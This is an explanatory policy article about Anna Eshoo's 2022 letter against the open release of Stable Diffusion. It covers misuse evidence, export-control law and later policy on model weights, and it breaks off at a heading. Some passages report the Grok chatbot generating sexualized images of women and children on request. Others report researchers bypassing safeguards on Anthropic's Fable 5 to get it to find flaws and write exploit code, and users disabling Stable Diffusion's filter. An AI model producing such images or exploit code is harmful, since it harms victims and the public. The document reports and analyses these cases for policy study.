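# Anna Eshoo's 2022 letter against the open release of Stable Diffusion

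## The release of Stable Diffusion and what the letter asked for

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to two White House officials about Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI, a London company, had announced the program's public release four weeks earlier, and anyone with a decent gaming computer could download it and run it at home. Eshoo called the release unsafe and asked the officials to use any powers they had, "including export controls", to act against it and similar releases. Export controls are US rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical data abroad or to foreign persons. Her letter was an early example in Congress of the continuing dispute over whether developers should publish AI models for anyone to download.

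Eshoo addressed the letter to Jake Sullivan, the National Security Advisor, and Alondra Nelson, then acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Her office titled its press release "Eshoo Urges NSA & OSTP to Address Unsafe AI Practices", where "NSA" means the National Security Advisor, not the National Security Agency.

Sources disagree on the letter's date. Vote Smart's *Anna Eshoo's Public Statements on Issue*, part of an archive of politicians' records, dates it September 20, 2022. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a think tank's blog post against the letter, gives September 22. Eshoo most likely dated the letter the 20th and her office released it on the 22nd. The office waited a week to release her next letter on AI, in October.

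Eshoo had represented a Silicon Valley district since 1993 and helped lead the Congressional AI Caucus. In a later joint letter on a California AI bill, she and Zoe Lofgren, another California Democrat, wrote that they had helped write and pass many laws on the risks of AI, including the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Eshoo also often wrote to federal agencies. A week before the Stable Diffusion letter, she had written to the head of the Federal Trade Commission about location data. Such letters have no legal force, but they alert officials to a concern and record the writer's position.

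### A model anyone could download

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from descriptions such as "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars", an example from the developers' instructions. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* describes the training. A program first compresses each training picture by a factor of eight per side, so that 512 by 512 pixels become a 64 by 64 grid, which reduces the computing needed. It then adds random noise to the grid, and a neural network tries to predict that noise, using the picture's caption as a clue. When the prediction is wrong, the network's internal numbers are adjusted slightly. The developers ran more than a million rounds of this, with 2,048 pictures in each round. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and gradually removes what it predicts to be noise, guided by the user's text. A decoder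 then expands the grid into a full-size picture.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and the code can run the model. Stable Diffusion's weights came to a few gigabytes, and Stability AI said in its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, that the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in September 2022 that people could run it at home on fairly cheap off-the-shelf hardware.

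OpenAI, by contrast, offered only hosted access to DALL-E 2, the best-known text-to-image model of that summer. People used the model through OpenAI's website, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's servers. In July, OpenAI moved the service to a wider test and planned to admit a million people from a waiting list (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. OpenAI rejected uploads of realistic faces and requests for the likeness of public figures, and it had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. Its content policy banned violent, adult and political images, and it used both software and staff to monitor for misuse.

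All of that depends on the developer running the model. A developer offering hosted access can refuse a request, ban a user or tighten a filter overnight. When a model has open weights, meaning anyone can download them, users run it on their own machines and the developer never sees their requests. In the week of the release, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) described the difference as "they released the whole thing".

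Stability AI offered its model both as a download and through a paid website, DreamStudio. According to The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000*, the website blocked prompts likely to produce sexual or violent pictures. The article also says the local version ran without restrictions, which is a slight overstatement because the download included a safety filter that was on by default. The filter was a separate program that checked each finished picture and blocked unwanted ones, but Stability AI told users in its announcement that they could readily adjust its settings.

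Stable Diffusion and DALL·E were producing similar numbers of images. Before the public release, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported that over 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day. When OpenAI dropped its waiting list later in September, its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. Eshoo objected to the loss of control over what people made, rather than to the number of images.

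### Who made it, on what terms and at what cost

Eshoo's letter treated Stable Diffusion as Stability AI's alone, but its lead developers worked elsewhere. Robin Rombach was in a research group at LMU Munich that had earlier been the CompVis lab at Heidelberg, and Patrick Esser was at Runway, a video software company. Stability AI supported them with its own generative AI team and computing power, and the volunteer research communities EleutherAI and LAION also helped. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) attributes the August 22 release of the code and weights to Stability AI, as did the company's own announcement. But in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a filing to a US Commerce Department agency, Stability AI attributed the release of version 1.0 to the CompVis team and of version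 1.5 to Runway, and wrote that it had taken over exclusive development only in late 2022. Eshoo can hardly be faulted for relying on the company's August announcement, but who published the weights, and from which country, matters for a remedy based on US export law. The research group was German and Stability AI was British, while the training ran, according to the model card, on Amazon's cloud in the eastern United States.

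The licence, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), names Rombach and Esser as copyright holders. It gives everyone a free, worldwide and irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the model, including commercially. In return, users agree not to use the model to break any applicable law, exploit or harm minors, spread verifiable falsehoods in order to hurt others, or defame or harass people. They also may not use it to give medical advice, discriminate against protected groups, or predict who will commit a crime. Anyone who distributes the model must bind the next user to the same restrictions. The restrictions do not mention adult pornography or violent images, so the licence allows both unless they break another term or a law. The licensors also reserve a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but this has little effect on a copy stored on someone else's computer. In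 practice, they could take a user to court after the misuse, if they could identify the user.

Stable Diffusion was cheap to train by the standards of the field. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, said training took about 150,000 hours of processor time on 256 Nvidia A100 chips, worth about $600,000 at market prices. The model card lists the same number of hours. Jack Clark also put the cost below $600,000 in *Import AI 304*, a newsletter on AI research, but in *Import AI 328*, Clark (2023) put it at around $300,000 and again credited Mostaque. The two figures may assume different hourly rates, since 150,000 hours would cost $600,000 at $4 an hour and $300,000 at $2. By May 2023, the startup Mosaic had trained a comparable model for under $50,000. At these prices, a great many companies and universities around the world could have trained a similar model themselves.

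On October 17, eight weeks after the release, Stability AI (2022) reported that more than 200,000 developers had downloaded and licensed Stable Diffusion, and that DreamStudio had well over a million registered users. Both figures are the company's own, from a press release about its fundraising, and the developer count excludes any copies people passed to one another.

### Eshoo's argument

Eshoo made her request at the start of her letter, which Vote Smart reproduces in full, and repeated it in nearly the same words at the end. In between, she first contrasted Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, writing that Stable Diffusion was available to anyone "without any hard restrictions". She evidently meant restrictions that a user cannot remove, because she later acknowledged both the licence terms and the safety filter, and objected that people could easily get round the filter by using the open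 code. She was right about that, and Stability AI had said much the same about its filter's settings. But the licence and the default filter were both steps against misuse, which is hard to square with her charge that the company "took no discernable steps" before the release. Her complaint would have been stronger if she had written that neither could stop a determined user.

She then argued that the misuse was foreseeable. In a phrase familiar from negligence law, she wrote that Stability AI "knew or should have known" what people would do with the model. As evidence she cited reports of violent and sexual pictures and a message in which Mostaque told users who wanted to make offensive images to do it on their own graphics cards. She could also have cited the developers' model card, in which Rombach and Esser listed as misuse the impersonation of people without their consent, disinformation,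 and depictions of extreme violence and gore. They warned that the training data contained adult material and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". They had taken the list of misuses from the card of another model, DALL-E Mini, which if anything helps Eshoo's case, since it means the field already knew of these dangers. Eshoo took for granted the harder point, that a developer who foresees misuse must therefore withhold the weights.

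Eshoo then cited reporting that Stability AI had released the model to attract funding and was in talks to raise capital, and she argued that people who release unsafe models should not "benefit from their carelessness". Four weeks later the company announced $101 million from investors led by Coatue, Lightspeed Venture Partners and O'Shaughnessy Ventures. The announcement supports the reports of talks, but it doesn't establish that the company released the model to attract funding. Mostaque's stated reason was that AI would solve big problems only if it was "open and accessible to all".

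Eshoo shared some of that aim. She commended Stability AI for wanting to democratize access to AI and called herself an advocate of the same thing. She preferred a public approach, and pointed to her legislation for a detailed plan for a national research cloud, later known as the National AI Research Resource. Through it, the government would provide computing power, data and testing tools to researchers who could not afford their own. She suggested that wider access of this kind might weaken the incentive to release unsafe models. She did not explain how, but presumably academics with public computers to work on would depend less on companies giving their models away. The cloud could meet the needs of a university lab but would do little for the artists and hobbyists who made up much of Stable Diffusion's public. It was also still a plan in 2022, when the model's weights were already on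 people's computers.

Eshoo then based her proposed remedy on a comparison with nuclear technology. She wrote that nuclear information and materials can produce energy or "horrible atrocities", and that AI models are similarly dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. Because the government already applies export controls to various kinds of dual-use technical data, she argued that it should look into applying them to unsafe AI models. The comparison is a large one for an image generator, and the harms she named alongside it were child pornography, misinformation and disinformation.

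### What she asked for, and what came back

Eshoo "strongly" urged Sullivan and Nelson to use any authorities they had to address Stable Diffusion and similar releases. In the body of the letter, she asked them only to "investigate the possibility" of using export controls. She also asked them to brief her office on any further authorities the executive branch might need, which would help her decide whether to write a bill. The Commerce Department, not either addressee, issues export licences for commercial technology, so the most they could have done was start a policy process.

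Eshoo did not propose a rule or define "unsafe". Her closest approach to a standard was her complaint that people could use Stable Diffusion to make images that DALL-E 2 blocked, including propaganda, violent imagery and pornography. Much of this material is lawful in the United States. A company may refuse to generate it on its own servers for any reason. It would be quite different for a government to use the same list as the test for an export licence, and Eshoo did not examine that step.

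Within a month she wrote to the same two offices again, this time about biosecurity. DataGuidance's *USA*, a notice from a legal-news service, reports that she sent the second letter on October 18 and announced it on October 25. Eshoo warned that people could easily redirect AI models built to find new drugs towards designing lethal molecules, and she cited Stable Diffusion as an example of the harm that follows when developers release models without safeguards. Biosecurity is a much better fit for a National Security Advisor than offensive pictures are, and Eshoo continued to work on it. Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, from July 2023, describes a bipartisan bill she presented on the subject.

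No public reply from the White House to either letter is known, and DataGuidance's account of the October letter does not mention an answer to the September one. Sullivan's or Nelson's staff may have briefed Eshoo's office in private, as she had asked.

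## The claims of harm and the evidence for them

Eshoo based her request on what people had done with Stable Diffusion in its first month. Some of her allegations were better documented than others, and she cited no case to support the most serious one, which concerned sexual images of children.

### What each allegation rested on

Eshoo's best-supported claim concerned pornography of real people. She wrote that, according to reports, several threads on 4chan, an anonymous and lightly moderated message board, were devoted to Stable Diffusion pornography, some of it showing real people. *Incident 314* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and abuses, records much the same thing, but its only source is one TechCrunch article. The evidence from Reddit is firmer. Andy Baio reported in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022) that two days after the release, Reddit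 banned three forums for sexual images made with the model, citing its rule against non-consensual intimate media. Baio presumed that the cause was a rush of fake celebrity nudes.

Some of the misuse began before the public release on August 22. Stability AI had announced on August 10 that about 1,000 researchers would get the model. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that the weights leaked before the release and that 4chan users made pornography with them. The AI Incident Database dates the episode to August 17. Eshoo placed the misuse after the release, which is slightly unfair to the company. But the leak supports her wider argument, because it suggests that sharing weights with a thousand people is close to publishing them.

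There was much less evidence for the claim that people had posted pictures of "violently beaten Asian women" in online chat rooms, for which Eshoo gave no number, date or place. Later research makes part of it more believable. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) found that prompts containing the words "asian" or "japanese" mainly produced explicit nudity, while "u.s. american" and "nigerian" produced ordinary pictures. That is a strong bias against Asian women, but it concerns nudity, not violence. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, by Rando, Paleka and colleagues, found that the default safety filter aimed to block sexual content and ignored violence, so it would probably not have stopped pictures of beaten women.

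Eshoo also accused Stability AI of giving "directions for how to misuse the model". Her evidence was a message from Mostaque on Discord, the chat service where the company ran its test. He told users who wanted to make "NSFW" (sexual or otherwise unsuitable for work) or offensive things to "make it on your own GPUs [graphics processors] when the model is released". Testers were still using the company's machines at the time, so he was probably telling them not to make such images there. Eshoo added that he listed compatible GPUs "for the sake of using it to generate illicit content", but that purpose is her inference. Stability AI gave everyone similar hardware advice in its release announcement, and "offensive" does not mean illegal. Still, the message shows that Mostaque expected people to make such images and knew that the company's rules would apply only on its own servers. In an interview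 that August, which Baio quotes, he said that people use technology "in horrible ways, and good ways as well" and that the benefits far outweighed the harm.

The licence and the safety filter contradict Eshoo's charge of "no discernable steps" before release, though the dates make the filter look hurried. The history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022) shows that the filter's files were added to the model's public repository on August 20, two days before the release. A copy of that history on Hugging Face (2022), the site that distributed the weights, shows that the maintainers added a description of the filter to the model's page only on August 30. Stability AI had also tested the model with thousands of users before release and said it had used what it learned. In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, the MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen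 and Yew called the company's measures "mostly-ineffective", which is fairer than saying there were none.

Eshoo wrote that it was "both plausible and probable" that people had made pornographic images of real minors on their own computers, and that these had "created a market" for illegal images. She said the extent was "unknowable" because the model was open. She was right that nobody could count images on private computers, but for the same reason she had no evidence that the images existed or that anybody was buying them. In 2022 her claim was only a reasonable prediction.

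She also listed propaganda, disinformation and possible breaches of corporate copyright, again without an example. Disinformation was probably the weakest of these claims, because the model had flaws that would seriously hamper anyone trying to fake a news photograph. The developers warned in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card* that it could not write legible text, often got faces wrong and did badly on scenes that combined several objects.

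### Where a developer can intervene

All these allegations rested on a more general claim that harm followed because Stability AI had given up control. A developer can act against misuse at five points, most of which depend on who runs the model.

| Point of control | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer can remove unwanted pictures before training, and can retrain later | The developer can do the same before release, but users can train the model further on whatever they like |
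| Prompt | The developer can refuse a request | Only the user sees the request |
| Output | The developer can check each picture before sending it | The filter runs on the user's machine, and the user can switch it off |
| Account | The developer can suspend a user or report them to the police | Users need no account |
| Recall | The developer can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once | The developer can take down its own copy, but downloaded copies keep working |

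OpenAI used nearly all of these measures for DALL-E 2. Casper and colleagues counted ten, including outside testers who tried to break the model, filters on both prompts and pictures, and bans for users who entered too many suspicious prompts. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures from DALL-E 2, but their evidence was anecdotal, mostly posts by Reddit users who had tried and failed, and had often been banned. Stability AI also restricted prompts on its own website, where it had the same control.

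Casper and colleagues also held OpenAI partly responsible. OpenAI kept its model's weights private but published a paper with many details of its method. Casper and colleagues argued that these details, and the proof that such a model was possible, helped others to build copies, so control had begun to weaken before anybody released any weights.

Training data is the only area where a developer's choice still has an effect after release. A model trained without explicit pictures is worse at making them, whoever runs it. Yet Stable Diffusion's developers did the least in this area. The model card lists filters for picture size, estimated beauty and watermarks, but none for the adult material that its authors knew was in the data. Eshoo's letter did not mention training data. It would have given her a much better argument than the Discord message, because the developers had full control over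 the data but exercised little of that control.

Even clean data gives only partial protection, because users can train open weights further. Casper and colleagues noted that tools already available in 2022 could adapt a model to a particular person using three to five pictures. People later shared such adaptations online. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, the German security institute Fraunhofer AISEC summarizes a later study of the names, descriptions and tags of thousands of text-to-image models that anyone could download from two popular sites. Of the models built to imitate real people, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs that their makers meant them for sexual images, although both sites' terms forbade this. These findings show how makers advertised the models, but they don't establish what users produced with them.

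### What came to light about images of children

Evidence for Eshoo's prediction appeared within a year. In 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety group Thorn, found that people were already using openly available image models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Stable Diffusion*, a product review by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, adds that people had used Stable Diffusion to make such images and then sold them online. It is not clear whether this market existed when Eshoo wrote.

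In December 2023 the Stanford group published a study of Stable Diffusion's training data. The model was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion web links to captioned pictures, compiled by a German non-profit with money from Stability AI. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, started with entries that LAION's own software had scored as probably unsafe. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he compared the pictures with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, then looked for others that closely resembled the matches. He worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and other groups that could lawfully check the results. 404 Media reported that the study found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside bodies had confirmed 1,008.

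That is about one entry in 1.8 million, and probably an undercount, because many of the links were dead by then and Thiel tested only part of the list. LAION (2023) replied that it distributed links and no pictures, which is true but does not help anyone who used the links to download the pictures for training. It also withdrew the dataset, on the eve of the report's publication according to Fortune (2023). 404 Media reported that LAION's leaders had discussed the possibility of such material in their public chat well before then.

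The finding is narrower than some headlines suggested. Stable Diffusion was trained on English-language subsets of the list, so it may not have seen all 3,226 images. A model can also combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult pornography, without having seen any abuse. Mostaque had made this point a year earlier. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported his comment when the company began filtering its training data: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." The finding also depended on LAION having published the list, which allowed Thiel to search it. OpenAI had not published DALL-E 2's data, so outsiders could not search it in the same way.

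LAION issued a cleaned version in August 2024 after checking its links against lists from its partners and removing 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Thiel praised the work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". That week Runway took an older version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging Face. The Stanford researchers had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models. By then people had been downloading and copying the model for almost two years, and Runway could not withdraw those copies.

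In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against Steven Anderegg, a 42-year-old Wisconsin man whom it accused of using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of young children and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy. Investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his messages, which the model's developers could not have seen. Prosecutors relied on federal obscenity law, which covers images of children who do not exist. In February 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge, holding that *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 Supreme Court decision, protects the private possession of obscene material at home. He let the charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending obscene material to a minor go ahead, and the government appealed the dismissal. If the ruling stands, it will be legal to keep some of what Eshoo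 called "illegal depictions of minors" at home when no real child appears in them, but not to make or send them.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it taken down, has published figures over the longest period. In January 2026 it reported that its analysts had found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse during 2025, up from 13 the year before. About 65% belonged to the most severe category in British law. The figures count only what analysts found, so they show a steep rise but don't measure the total, and they concern video models that came after Stable Diffusion. In 2023 the foundation also reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where nobody could detect them. In 2025 it said that the makers of the new videos appeared to have further trained freely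 available models on real abuse footage. They could not have done this with a model on somebody else's server.

### Whether openness made the difference

None of this yet shows that Stability AI caused much harm by publishing the weights, since people also misuse cameras and photo editors. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. It sets out six steps for anyone claiming such a risk: describe the threat exactly, establish how common it was without open models, establish what defences existed, show evidence of added harm, ask how easily new defences could deal with it, and state the assumptions. Most of the earlier studies it examines skipped several steps. Eshoo also skipped several, and she compared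 Stable Diffusion only with DALL-E 2, not with older tools.

Sexual deepfakes, meaning faked sexual pictures or videos of real people, are a good test of Eshoo's argument. Someone takes ordinary photographs of a woman and uses them to make a sexual picture to humiliate or blackmail her. This was already common before 2022. People in Reddit forums had for years used Photoshop to paste celebrities' faces onto pornography, Vice reported when the site closed those forums. Reddit closed them in February 2018, along with a newer forum for AI-made videos, according to DW. Existing defences were poor. Casper and colleagues wrote that police had told victims simply to "go offline".

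Stable Diffusion made it easier to fake images of people. Photoshop takes skill, and older AI methods needed many pictures of the victim or a lot of time. "If Photoshop is like a musket, Stable Diffusion is like an assault rifle," Casper and colleagues wrote. The comparison is exaggerated, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Skilled forgers were targeting celebrities long before 2022, but not schoolgirls or office workers, who lose the most when a fake takes minutes and no skill to make. The marginal risk is substantial for them and much smaller for political disinformation, since a propagandist who needs one convincing fake can pay someone to make it by hand.

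A columnist in the Taipei Times (2022) thought that if Stability AI had kept the weights private, "someone else would have" released such a tool, which is hard to dispute given a training cost of about $600,000. Casper and colleagues partly agreed. They thought that generators of offensive content were probably inevitable, but "not this soon", and that a delay would have given law and safety research time to catch up. The value of that time depends on whether anyone would have used it, and judging by their record, lawmakers and police might well not have.

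### Grok and the limits of hosted access

Eshoo's contrast between the two companies also assumed that a developer who keeps the weights will use the control this gives. In the winter of 2025–26, Elon Musk's company xAI did not use that control over its chatbot Grok, which runs on the company's servers and is built into the social network X. Users asked Grok's picture-editing feature to undress women and children in photographs. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats cited estimates that between December 29 and January 8 Grok generated 23,000 sexualized images of children and at least 1.8 million posts with sexualized images of women. One researcher had counted 7,751 sexualized images in a single hour. The estimate for children includes images that may not meet the legal definition of CSAM, but even a small fraction of it would be a large number for eleven days.

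xAI could have intervened at every point in the table above. It saw the prompts, produced the pictures on its own machines and knew the accounts. X then published many of the results as replies, where the victims and everyone else could see them, so the company was running the generator and the distribution together. This is a worse record than anything Eshoo could document against Stability AI in 2022, and it came from the kind of release she preferred. Withholding the weights makes safeguards possible, and somebody still has to want them.

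However, researchers cannot rank the two cases by size. They could estimate Grok's output because so much of it appeared publicly on X, but they cannot do the same for Stable Diffusion, for the reason Eshoo gave.

The Grok and Stable Diffusion cases also ended differently, because officials could reach Grok's owner. On January 16, days after opening an investigation, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ordered xAI to stop (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, by then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Musk the same day. X had already changed its policy that week, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026). A host can apply a new policy to every user at once, and a regulator can punish it for failing to, though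 the policy may be badly enforced and this one came after the harm. When Runway withdrew its old version of Stable Diffusion, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

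## Export controls as the proposed remedy

Export controls were the only tool Eshoo named in her letter. They don't apply to most published material, so they were poorly suited to a model that people around the world had already downloaded. A rule in force before the release might have done more.

### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian and dual-use items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations.

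An exporter first checks whether the rules published by the Bureau of Industry and Security cover the item. They cover almost anything in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. They exclude items that another department alone controls, such as weapons on the State Department's list. An item can also count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California gives controlled source code to a colleague who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, the law treats this "deemed export" as a shipment to the colleague's home country.

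Next, the exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a reason for control, such as national security. Covered items not on the list usually need no licence. The exporter must then check the destination, recipient and intended use, because even an unlisted item may need a licence if it is going to an embargoed country, a blacklisted company or a foreign weapons programme. If the export needs a licence and no exception covers it, the exporter applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on certain exports by writing privately to a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

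Export controls do not cover most published software. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough to qualify for the exclusion.

Encryption is a partial exception, because published encryption code escapes the rules only if it meets extra conditions. For non-standard encryption, these include emailing the government the code's web address. This light treatment followed two free-speech lawsuits. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that the licence requirement for source code unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.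 In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Both cases concerned code that people can read, whereas a model's weights are numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech.

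### Stable Diffusion under the rules of 2022

It is uncertain whether Stable Diffusion was ever an American item. The research group was German and Stability AI was British, but the model was trained on computers in the United States, and Hugging Face, an American company, distributed the weights. The U.S. government could have claimed jurisdiction on those grounds.

Export controls would have achieved little, because the weights were already public when Eshoo wrote. The best counterargument is that the licence required anyone who passed the model on to include its list of forbidden uses, which might count as a restriction on "further dissemination". This argument is weak, because the licence allowed anyone to give the model to anyone and limited only what they did with it.

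Even without the publication exclusion, an exporter would probably not have needed a licence for most countries. In January 2020 the Commerce Department had listed one narrow kind of AI software, used to analyse satellite and aerial imagery, but it had not listed image generators. The rules on intended use cover uses such as missiles and military intelligence, not pornography or fake news photographs.

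BIS could have added an entry for image generators, but it would have come too late for this model, since nobody can recall open weights, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). An export rule also does nothing about Americans who misuse a model in the United States, as a Just Security article on open models points out. Neither Steven Anderegg, the Wisconsin defendant, nor any American on 4chan would have needed an export licence to run Stable Diffusion there.

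### The case for a rule before release

Eshoo's proposal makes more sense in light of how export controls would affect open releases. Posting model weights on a public website makes them available to foreigners, so a developer who needed a licence for foreign recipients would have to check the nationality of everyone who downloaded the model. Just Security objects that such checks would destroy "the core of open access". For Eshoo that would have been the attraction, because such a licence rule amounts to a ban on publishing without permission and, as a side effect, would protect Americans from misuse at home.

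Export controls might well have deterred Stability AI, which was about to raise $101 million, much of it from American investors, and relied on American cloud computers. Few companies in that position would knowingly break US export law. The controls would have had less effect on developers with foreign funding and computers, many of whom could have afforded to train a similar model.

The publication exclusion would not have been an absolute bar either, because the government can amend its own regulation, as it did for guns in January 2020. Since then, files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame have stayed under export control even after someone posts them online. Model weights are similar in that a downloaded file is ready to use with the right code. But the gun rule covers a narrow class of files, each with one obvious product,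 while a text-to-image model can make billions of harmless pictures. A rule for weights would therefore have to define which weights are dangerous.

Eshoo asked what further powers the executive branch needed, and did not claim that the existing rules were adequate. A competent answer would have been that the publication exclusion prevented export controls on openly released models, that the Commerce Department could amend it, and that courts might object on free-speech grounds. Her question was sensible, although it came too late to affect Stable Diffusion.

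### What the government did about weights, 2023–2025

In October 2023, a year after Eshoo's letter, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to study powerful models with open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, took on the study. There is no evidence that Eshoo's letter prompted the order. The order mainly concerned models that had at least tens of billions of weights and could pose serious security risks, while Stable Diffusion had about one billion weights.

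NTIA gathered public comments, including Stability AI's, and published its report in July 2024. It assessed the marginal risk of open weights and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and be ready to act. The report discussed AI-generated CSAM and sexual images of real people but did not recommend export controls or any other immediate limit on publication.

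In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule, which put model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, under the code 4E091. The rule covered only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Stable Diffusion's training took less than a five-hundredth of that, even if every chip ran at top speed throughout. The rule also exempted any model with published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains. BIS had concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule therefore did not restrict the open releases that Eshoo had wanted to control, and treated the theft or transfer of secret weights as the danger.

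In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. A year later, the law firm Mayer Brown still described this as a "non-enforcement policy", presumably because the formal repeal was unfinished. Either way, BIS was not enforcing any control on weights.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The government next applied export controls to hosted models, which Eshoo had presented as the safer choice, over concerns about hacking rather than images. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic had let the government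 test Fable 5 beforehand, and the government had approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg obtained a copy. Its story, reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access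 to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and says that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which is known for publishing its models' weights. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order withheld from foreigners an ability they could already get elsewhere.

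#### Was access an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Dawn quotes an export control expert saying the department had never used it. The other is 15 CFR 744.22(b), which lets BIS send an "is informed" letter when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that worry some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for applying the provision to all foreigners worldwide.

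A more basic problem was that a person who uses a hosted model never receives the model. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software on a company's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies had relied on those opinions for years. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

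Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation. A rival can ask a hosted model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Most users receive programs as object code, the form that a computer runs, and engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. Yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make handing over object code an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

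The essay's further suggestion that Anthropic might have used the publication exclusion is less convincing, because the millions of people who could use Fable 5 could not copy it or pass it on. The essay also says that giving someone the weights probably is a release of technology. Export law therefore fits the transfer of weights much better than it fits hosted access. Once the developer publishes the weights, however, the exclusion removes them from the rules.

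#### Questions from Congress and the end of the order

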